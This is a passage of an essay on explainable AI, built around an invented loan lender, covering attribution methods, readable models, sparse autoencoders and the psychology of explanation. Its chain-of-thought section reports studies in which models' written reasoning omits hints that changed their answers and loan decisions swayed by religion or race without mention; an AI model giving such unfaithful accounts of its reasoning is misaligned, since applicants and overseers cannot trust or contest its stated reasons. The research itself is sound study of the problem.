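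The theorem is about worst cases, so the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten neural networks on each and compared the attributions with the effect of slightly changing the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

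*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It addresses the problem by attributing the output to groups of features instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model, many times if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to check whether a reasonably smooth model is sensitive to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For the invented loan, one query would be enough, because the lender can rerun the formula without the debt. The counterfactual search does much the same for larger models.

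### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have passed some of the older tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable, whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports a similar result for a new attribution method. But this test only rules out maps that don't depend on the model, and a map that does depend on it can still be wrong about it. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to any new method that is complete and linear.

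Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether explanations from SHAP and LIME contradicted the behaviour of models that predicted Californian house prices or the quality of red wine. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the features with the largest attributions had the largest effects on the predictions.

| Test | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
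|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked feature did not move the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Effects of the top two features were not in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Both methods did far better than random numbers, but between 26 and 33 per cent of the features they treated as irrelevant still affected the prediction or the explanation. Spieker and colleagues caution that a failed check does not always mean the explanation method is wrong, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. Someone reading a refusal letter can take the order of the reasons fairly seriously, but the exact percentages much less so.

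*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found mixed results when it tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers intervened on each feature and measured the effect. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, and SHAP did not significantly help predict their direction. In the simpler of the two set-ups, the plain weights of a linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41, which fits the earlier finding that a simpler tool sometimes works better than SHAP.

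People who apply these methods often do not check the explanations they produce. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem and used post-hoc explanations, mostly SHAP or LIME. In 81 per cent of them, the researchers called their model explainable without evaluating the explanations. Results vary so much between datasets that a good result on one is a poor reason to skip evaluation on another.

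### Rudin's alternative

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

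An explanation can predict a model's outputs accurately but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may not have used race beyond those correlations. This objection to the explanation does not affect the separate finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones.

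The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and offers several pieces of evidence. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A method called CORELS produced a model that was about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and it fits in four lines:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
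- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the list gains another rule only when that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in principle, but CORELS finished it in under a minute on these data. The resulting list is not obviously fair, since it treats young men more harshly than young women, but a defendant's lawyer can see this and object. Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin notes that if staff had a 1 per cent chance of entering each of the 130 factors wrongly, more than half of defendants would have at least one mistake in their COMPAS data.

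Rudin's other main examples are a credit-scoring competition and a project on New York's electrical grid. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competitors to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well as black boxes, and one of them won a prize. On the grid project, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Accuracy improved more when the researchers could see what a model was doing, which helped them find and correct problems in the data.

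Rudin also suggests why readable models might often do well. When data is limited, many different models are usually about equally accurate. Researchers call this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. This conjecture is plausible, but a lender cannot infer from it whether such a model exists for its own data.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

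The opposing view is common among people who build explanation tools. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and London assumes something similar in an argument about hospitals. Wachter and colleagues fear that a legal duty to convey a model's logic to lay people could rule out many standard methods. Rudin criticises a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart is not based on any data, and Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree method with a 2018 deep learning model.

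The 2026 experiment by Spieker and colleagues gives the opposing view some support. They trained 85 models of six types on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best model's. For house prices, 16 models qualified, all of them boosted ensembles, which usually combine many small decision trees. For wine, 27 qualified, all of them boosted or other tree ensembles. No linear model or neural network qualified on either dataset. Both datasets were ordinary tables with meaningful columns, the kind of data on which Rudin expects simple models to do well.

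But Spieker and colleagues were not testing Rudin's claim, and their collection did not include optimised rule lists or the other readable models that Rudin recommends. The loan example shows how leaving out readable models can mislead. A plain sum of the two features would wrongly refuse people who have a low income but not the other feature, because it gives them 62.5 instead of 70. Adding one term for the combination removes the error, and the formula still fits on one line. A lender that tried only the plain sum would wrongly conclude that it had to give up accuracy to get a model people could read.

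Rudin admits that good readable models take more skill and computation to build. Companies also have little incentive to build them, because they can charge for a secret score with 130 inputs but would struggle to sell a four-line model that anyone can copy.

On this evidence, Rudin's claim that readable models are often as accurate as complex ones holds best for tables in which each column means something to a person, such as criminal records and credit histories. Rudin also cites studies of medical records in which logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did as well as deep networks. But the house-price results show that even for tables, not every simple model is accurate enough.

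The claim is much weaker for images, sound and text, where deep learning has large advantages. Rudin describes image classifiers that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with examples from the training photographs, about as accurately as the networks they are based on. People can follow that comparison, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar. No readable model can yet do what a large language model does.

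Consumer lending relies mostly on tabular data, so lenders have little excuse for not trying a readable model first. Rudin proposes that the law could forbid a black box for certain serious decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. That would be easier to enforce, and it does not depend on whether there is a general trade-off between accuracy and readability. If a lender's neural network were half a percentage point more accurate than the best readable model, regulators and applicants could at least debate whether the gain justified using a black box.

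## Reading a large model's internals and its stated reasoning

The invented lender could replace its formula with a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text. Lenders do not normally let such models make lending decisions, as *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) acknowledges, but researchers have tested how the models would decide. These decisions are harder to explain than a loan score. Instead of the earlier methods, researchers have tried studying what happens inside the model and reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

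### Why the methods for loan scores do not carry over

LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search all change the inputs and record how the score changes. The loan formula has two inputs, and we can change either one without changing the other. This is harder with a written application, because the same debt may come up in three sentences, and deleting the word "debt" from one of them produces text that no applicant would write.

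Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, met this problem when they used a language model to add or remove single facts in applications. A second model checked whether the edits had changed anything else, which eliminated 42 per cent of the facts they had planned to test. Some of the remaining edits still produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu called Miguel Garcia.

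The output is also hard to analyse, because a language model writes sentences that may differ each time. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, gets a number by allowing the model only two answers, A for approve and B for deny, and comparing how strongly it favours each. This gives an attribution method a number to analyse, but discards any reasons the model would have written. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead ran each prompt 30 times and counted how often a behaviour appeared. Even then, some outputs changed for no apparent reason. For example, a trivial rewording might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna.

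### How a sparse autoencoder works

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to describe the computations inside a trained network in terms people can understand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two steps. Researchers first look for features, the building blocks that the model computes with, and then for circuits, the processes by which features interact to produce an output.

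A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations, and each layer updates the list. A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the network represents more features than there are numbers in the list, by giving each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across the whole list. Researchers train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to recover those directions.

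Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text, here 500 million tokens, and record the activations at one layer. For each token this gives a list x of 2,304 numbers.
2. Convert x into a much longer list z of 73,728 feature values, using z = f(W₁x + b₁). The function f sets most of the values to zero, so only about 80 to 320 features are active at a time.
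3. Rebuild the original list as x̂ = W₂z + b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature values, so it penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some newer versions fix the number of active features directly.

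Suppose the activations for our applicant are just two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features: "low income" with direction (1, 0), "high debt" with direction (0, 1), and "low income and high debt" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first feature and four of the second rebuild (3, 4) exactly, at a penalty of 7λ. Five units of the third feature also rebuild it exactly, at a penalty of 5λ. The loss is therefore lower with the third feature, regardless of which of the two descriptions the language model uses to decide about the loan.

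### Labelling features and testing them

An autoencoder's features come without names. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. They can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. Early work of this kind found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

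A label describes when a feature is active, not what effect it has. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that researchers find features by observation but use them by intervention, and that a strong association does not guarantee a large effect. For example, a "debt" feature might be active in every application that mentions debt even if the decision depends on something else.

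*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) describes the direct test, which is called steering. Researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it runs, then compare the output with the model's output without the change. If strengthening the "high debt" feature never turns an approval into a refusal, the label may be accurate, but the feature does not explain the refusals.

### What work on internals has achieved so far

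*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reports one success, in lending. Given pairs of applicants who differed only in race, several openly available models recommended refusal or worse terms more often for minority applicants. The researchers traced where in the network the disparity arose and corrected it there. This reduced the average gap in loan terms between white and Black applicants by about a third, and by up to 70 per cent in the worst cases.

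Tools for reading activations have also helped auditors find hidden behaviour that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether the tools work as well on behaviour that nobody trained in on purpose. They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the causes. One model, asked to explain some code, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had probably caused it.

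Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into 1,294 claims about one model, each stating that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how likely each claim was to be true, with and without a sparse autoencoder. Using the autoencoder lowered the chance that it would rate a random true claim above a random false one by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Two newer tools did no better.

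The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6 per cent of the true claims. A planted behaviour is easier to find because it tends to show up as a concept that is absent from the prompt. The test excluded steering because it would have been too close to running the experiment. The results therefore provide little evidence about what researchers can learn by intervening, and the agent itself succeeded by intervening on prompts. Bilodeau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about feature attribution and recommended querying the model directly.

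Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt by comparing fully trained autoencoders with ones trained while some components stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

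This resembles the random-weights test for saliency maps, and the result is about as troubling. In one version, the directions could turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting positions, which leaves room for considerable learning. The comparison shows that the standard scores can't be used to determine whether an autoencoder has found the model's real features, but it doesn't show that trained autoencoders find nothing.

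In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features that they had chosen. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth type recovered 43 per cent. All four found mainly the most common features, so they would probably miss a rare circumstance that decides a few loan applications.

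Other researchers had already become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that autoencoders were worse than simple weighted sums of the activations at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes with simpler methods, though they do not rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

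A newer approach trains a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to investigate why a model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. However, this tool was among those that failed to help in the test by Karvonen and colleagues, who also found that older Claude models could usually guess the cause of the Russian replies from a description of the problem alone.

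### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer, even if it would look like the explanation a refused applicant wanted. The most common test of faithfulness uses hints. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

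In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and depended heavily on the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
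| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier figure. This does not show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the model itself may have changed. When Young used a different method to classify the same responses, the overall figure rose to 82.6 per cent. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. In Young's, models most often failed to mention the hints that appealed to authority or consistency.

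*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) gave models cues about what the user would prefer and counted how often the answer followed the preference even though the reasoning didn't mention deciding to follow it. Faithfulness depended on where and how the models received the cue.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a user sees. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the lender's letter came from the final answer, it could omit the deciding factor even when the reasoning had mentioned it.

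A model's stated reasoning can also have little effect on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each written step affected a small model's answer. A hint suggesting an answer raised the model's agreement with that answer from 37 to 95 per cent. With the hint present, most of the steps made no real difference to the answer, though they still read like an argument.

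### Loan decisions with an unmentioned cause

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 2,500 artificial loan applications. They looked for facts that changed a model's decisions but appeared in its reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

| Change to the application | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male applicant | 1.5 to 2.8 | Five of the seven |
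| Proficient English | 2.1 to 4.8 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 | Gemma 3 12B and 27B |
| Minority race or ethnicity | 2.0 to 6.0 | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B |
| Minority religion | 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one applicant and approved another when their applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning for the refusal treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, while its reasoning for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither cited religion. Across all the cases where religion reversed the decision, the reasoning cited it 12.4 per cent of the time.

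The effects are small, and some may come from edits that changed more than the researchers intended. Not every unmentioned factor is unfair, either. But an applicant who received the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that religion was involved.

### The case for written reasoning

Hint tests may set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since any short account of a large computation has to leave something out. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, with much more processing beneath them, which is a reason to expect omissions. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader needs. A summary of a loan decision can leave out how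 the model parsed a sentence, but not the applicant's religion if that determined the decision.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a different test. They think a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, which is close to what LIME tries to achieve with its weighted sums. They also expect hint tests to become less informative as better models stop falling for the hints. Their measure is

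gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 75 per cent of a model's decisions without its explanations and 81 per cent with them, their errors fall by 24 per cent, from 25 to 19 in every 100 decisions.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly profiles of people in medical and business data. The explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the errors, and the conclusion held when the researchers used the models' written reasoning instead. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five of the language models acting as observers. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

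A model's explanations are informative on average but sometimes badly wrong. A developer who reads thousands of them can learn from them overall, but the applicant receives only one, with nothing to indicate whether it is accurate.

### What a developer can fix and an applicant can contest

A developer with access to the model can use all of this work to prevent harm. The 3.7-point effect of religion means about 93 extra approvals in 2,500 applications, and a developer who discovers it can retrain the model or keep religion out of the applications. But an applicant cannot learn from this figure whether religion affected their own decision. Only the lender can check that, with a simple experiment that removes the sentence about religion from that person's application and runs the model again.

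Features are even harder for an applicant to use. With 160 active features per token, an application of 500 tokens would produce 80,000 feature activations at a single layer, each with a label that might be wrong. Some findings about a model's internals also don't involve a decision that anyone could contest. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* examines bias that remains inside a model whose decisions look fair. Developers should worry about that bias because it might affect later decisions, but no applicant has yet been denied a loan because of it.

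Sometimes the fault is in the stated reasons instead. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested language models on real American mortgage applications. Some models, most clearly Mistral, treated applications from minority neighbourhoods almost the same as others when deciding, but gave more, and different, reasons for refusing them, which an auditor who checked only approval rates would miss. Instructing models to avoid bias made them more likely to give these applicants the reason "Other", which is almost impossible to contest.

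*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that even methods designed to explain individual decisions, including LIME and counterfactuals, are of limited use for contesting them. Counterfactual advice on how to get a loan next time assumes that this refusal was correct. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) addresses the same problem because some scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision.

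The law does not seem to require a model's reasoning either. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), European rules concern systems and decisions, and companies whose AI acts in several steps are more likely to comply by reconstructing the inputs, the approvals and the outcome. For the refused applicant, that record would show where the debt figure came from, whereas a chain of thought might repeat the figure unchecked.

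### Basic science and its concepts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can reply that they never meant their explanations for loan applicants. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and places the field firmly in the second group. The field's researchers test hypotheses and refine theories. Writing for other specialists does not mean they have failed the public, just as a pharmacologist who worked out how lithium acts would not have failed patients by writing for other pharmacologists.

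This is a good defence of the research. Applicants could benefit from interpretability through less biased models, just as patients benefit from pharmacology through better drugs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also expresses the hope that understanding a model's internals will make the reasons for its decisions easier to obtain. But the defence means that a company cannot cite its interpretability research as proof that it explains its decisions to the people they affect. It also gives us reason to judge the work as science, and by that standard the results on random autoencoders are a serious problem.

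Williams and colleagues think part of the trouble is conceptual. Researchers often write as though a network had one true set of parts, and they treat it as a defect when a larger autoencoder splits one feature into several. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues suggest judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. On that view, neither description of the activations (3, 4) is the true one, and a developer who wanted to change only how the model treats debt would choose the description with separate features.

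They also complain that "feature" can mean either something in the model, such as a direction, or something in the world, such as debt. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. An auditor who confuses them could see that the "religion" feature was inactive and wrongly conclude that religion had played no part. The label might be wrong, or the model might also represent religion in another way.

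Researchers could perhaps work this out for themselves, and Williams and colleagues accept that some do. Their best evidence that philosophers help comes from research on whether models have special access to their own states. Early experiments measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model might be accurate because it had learned about similar systems from outside. One of them, Robert Long, helped design a better test, which measures whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same evidence.

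Mayne and colleagues found that models' written explanations of their own behavior were more useful than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, and inferred that self-knowledge was part of the reason. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on data about themselves and about each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as itself. The two teams used different models and tasks, so both findings could be right. But if models have no special access to their own workings, a model's account of a loan decision it made deserves no more trust than a well-informed outsider's.

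*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to use it for. A developer who wants to remove a bias and an applicant who wants to correct a debt record could therefore need different explanations of the same refusal, even if both explanations were true.

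## What psychology and philosophy say an explanation is

One event can have several true explanations, and which one is useful depends on who is asking and why. In an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, someone dies in a carriage accident. A doctor attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubs at the bend.

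Miller (2017; journal version 2019), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that XAI researchers were neglecting decades of work on such questions and that most of them relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. People who build models understand them far better than users do, so they are badly placed to judge what a user will find helpful. Miller called this "the inmates running the asylum", a phrase borrowed from the software designer Alan Cooper.

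The complaint was based on a small sample of papers, few of which built on social science. To address this, Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four main findings: explanations are contrastive, people select only one or two causes, probability matters less than we might expect, and explaining is a social activity.

### Why this and not that

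When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of something else. They often leave the alternative, called the foil, unsaid. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it shut, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a "Difference Condition", which requires a good answer to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil, the alternative that didn't happen. Miller applies this to imaginary software that identifies insects. In a simplified table, flies and beetles both have six legs and two wings, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. The number of eyes therefore explains why the software called something a fly rather than a beetle, and the number of legs doesn't. Without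 a foil, the answer would have to cover every feature the software uses.

People seem to explain things by contrast. Chin-Parker and Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a particular category. Those who described the robots mentioned more features overall, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished one category from another.

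Suppose our refused applicant asks why the lender approved someone else who also has a low income. Income doesn't distinguish the two, so the answer is debt alone. The answer can change with the comparison.

| The applicant's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me but approve someone else with a low income? | Your high debt |
| Why did I score 20 when someone else with high debt scored 60? | Your low income |
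| Why did you refuse me but approve someone with neither problem? | Your high debt, though your low income also reduced your score |

The last question is the hardest, because the two people differ in both respects. The philosopher Germund Hesslow thought the best explanation picks out the most differences, which favours citing both differences. Under Lipton's condition, an explanation must cite a cause of the refusal, but the lender would have refused this applicant even without the low income.

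The counterfactual search already has a natural foil, approval. SHAP's foil is the average score of 57.5, which no applicant can have, so SHAP explains a difference that few applicants would ask about.

A person can often work out the foil from context or the speaker's tone, but a lender that writes its letters in advance has to guess. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default. Software that diagnoses glaucoma, for example, could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. This default won't suit everyone. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every "why" question has a hidden foil, and someone who is simply curious may want the whole chain of causes.

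### Choosing one or two causes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story, only a few paragraphs long, about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car. Denis Hilton, another psychologist, found more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. Nobody explaining the death would list them all, so people must have some way of choosing which causes to give.

One way is to look for whatever was unusual. In one version of the story, Mr Jones takes an unusual route home, and in another he leaves work early. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being his relatives and complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants tended to change whichever detail was unusual in their version. When they imagined being relatives of the truck driver, a teenager on drugs, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

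The same habit explains why people blame the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals and not on oxygen in the air. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is present at every launch. People also prefer to cite deliberate actions, especially ones they disapprove of. In a story about someone who made several stops, participants were more likely to name a stop for a burger as a cause than to name a more respectable errand.

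These habits keep explanations short, but they could mislead our applicant. Suppose that nearly everyone who applies to this lender has high debt and few have a low income. "Because of your low income" would sound natural because the low income is unusual, even though a higher income alone would not get the applicant the loan. An applicant who wants recourse needs the fact that separates them from people the lender approved, whether or not it is unusual. A lender that copied people's tendency to pick blameworthy causes could also easily make every refusal sound like the applicant's fault.

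### The pregnant patient

Miller sums up the third finding as "Probabilities probably don't matter". The slides in Miller (2020), *Explainable AI*, illustrate it with a patient who has gained weight and feels tired and sick, and whose doctor considers four possible causes.

| Possible cause | What it explains | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped exercising | Weight gain | 80% |
| Mononucleosis | Tiredness | 50% |
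| Stomach virus | Nausea | 50% |
| Pregnancy | All three | 15% |

If the first three causes are independent, the probability that the patient has all of them is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

The three separate causes are more likely (20 per cent) than pregnancy (15 per cent), but pregnancy seems the better explanation because it accounts for everything at once.

The example, but not the percentages, comes from a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, whose participants preferred the pregnancy explanation. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, notes that the participants also judged pregnancy more likely than the other three causes together. They may have chosen the explanation they thought most probable, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one.

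Lombrozo's own experiments do show this. Students had to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both, while two other diseases caused one each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease. Lombrozo then told another 144 students how common each disease was. Even when the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease, more than a third chose the single disease.

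As a group, the students chose as if the single disease were initially about four times as likely as the pair. If the same factor applied to the patient in the slides, the odds of pregnancy would rise from 15:20 to 60:20, and about three in four people would choose pregnancy as the explanation.

Most of the students could do the mathematics, since 69 per cent solved a similar problem correctly, but they didn't use it here. When Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases, 17 per cent chose the simple explanation, compared with 61 per cent of those who had to work it out. So people do take probability into account if someone states it plainly.

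The preference for simple explanations also depends on what people are explaining. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that it was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects. It was modest when there was one effect, and it reversed in a third kind of case. A loan refusal is one effect, so applicants may prefer single causes less strongly than the alien experiments suggest.

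A preference for simplicity is useful when nobody knows the probabilities, because complicated hypotheses can fit chance patterns in the data and then fail on new cases. But the preference can distort how people remember the evidence. In another experiment, Lombrozo showed students examples of aliens with and without each disease. When the single disease was half as likely as the pair, students who chose it as the explanation later estimated that 19 per cent of aliens had it. Those who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent, and the true figure was about 7.

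A lender whose neural network refuses someone because of three small problems might attribute the refusal to only one of them in its letter. The applicant may find this letter more satisfying than an accurate one, but may also overestimate how much that problem matters to lenders.

Miller's third finding also concerns statistics used as reasons. A student who asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class did too, because they want to know what caused their own mark. A loan applicant may feel the same on hearing that people with high debt often default. The lender can truthfully say that the debt lowered the applicant's score, but not that it would leave them unable to keep up the payments, because a model trained on repayment records has found only a pattern.

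### Explaining as conversation

Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, treats an explanation as part of a conversation, subject to the conversational maxims described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, say as much as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear. An explanation should therefore leave out causes the listener already knows about.

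An experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues suggests that people adapt their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. Participants read a report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school, and then explained the assault to someone else. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, and others believed the listener knew how the fight had started. Participants tended to cite whatever they thought the listener didn't know.

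Too much detail can make an explanation worse. Tetlock and Boettger told some people that a student studied 3 hours a week and others that he studied 31, then asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme in both groups. The effect disappeared in a later study when the researchers said they had picked the details at random, which suggests that people normally assume they are being told things for a reason. A refusal letter that lists twenty factors could therefore lead an applicant to underestimate the one that decided the case.

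The wording of an explanation can also affect what people infer from it. The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues compared sentences such as "She went back because the key is in the house" and "She went back because she thinks the key is in the house". The first implies that the speaker agrees with her, while the second does not. Similarly, a lender could write "you have high debt" or "our records show that you have high debt". From the second version, the applicant can see that the decision rests on a record, which might be wrong.

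A conversation also lets the listener ask again. Miller argues that explanations from AI will often have to be interactive, because a system needs a way to respond when a person doesn't accept its first answer.

### Explanations people like and explanations that are true

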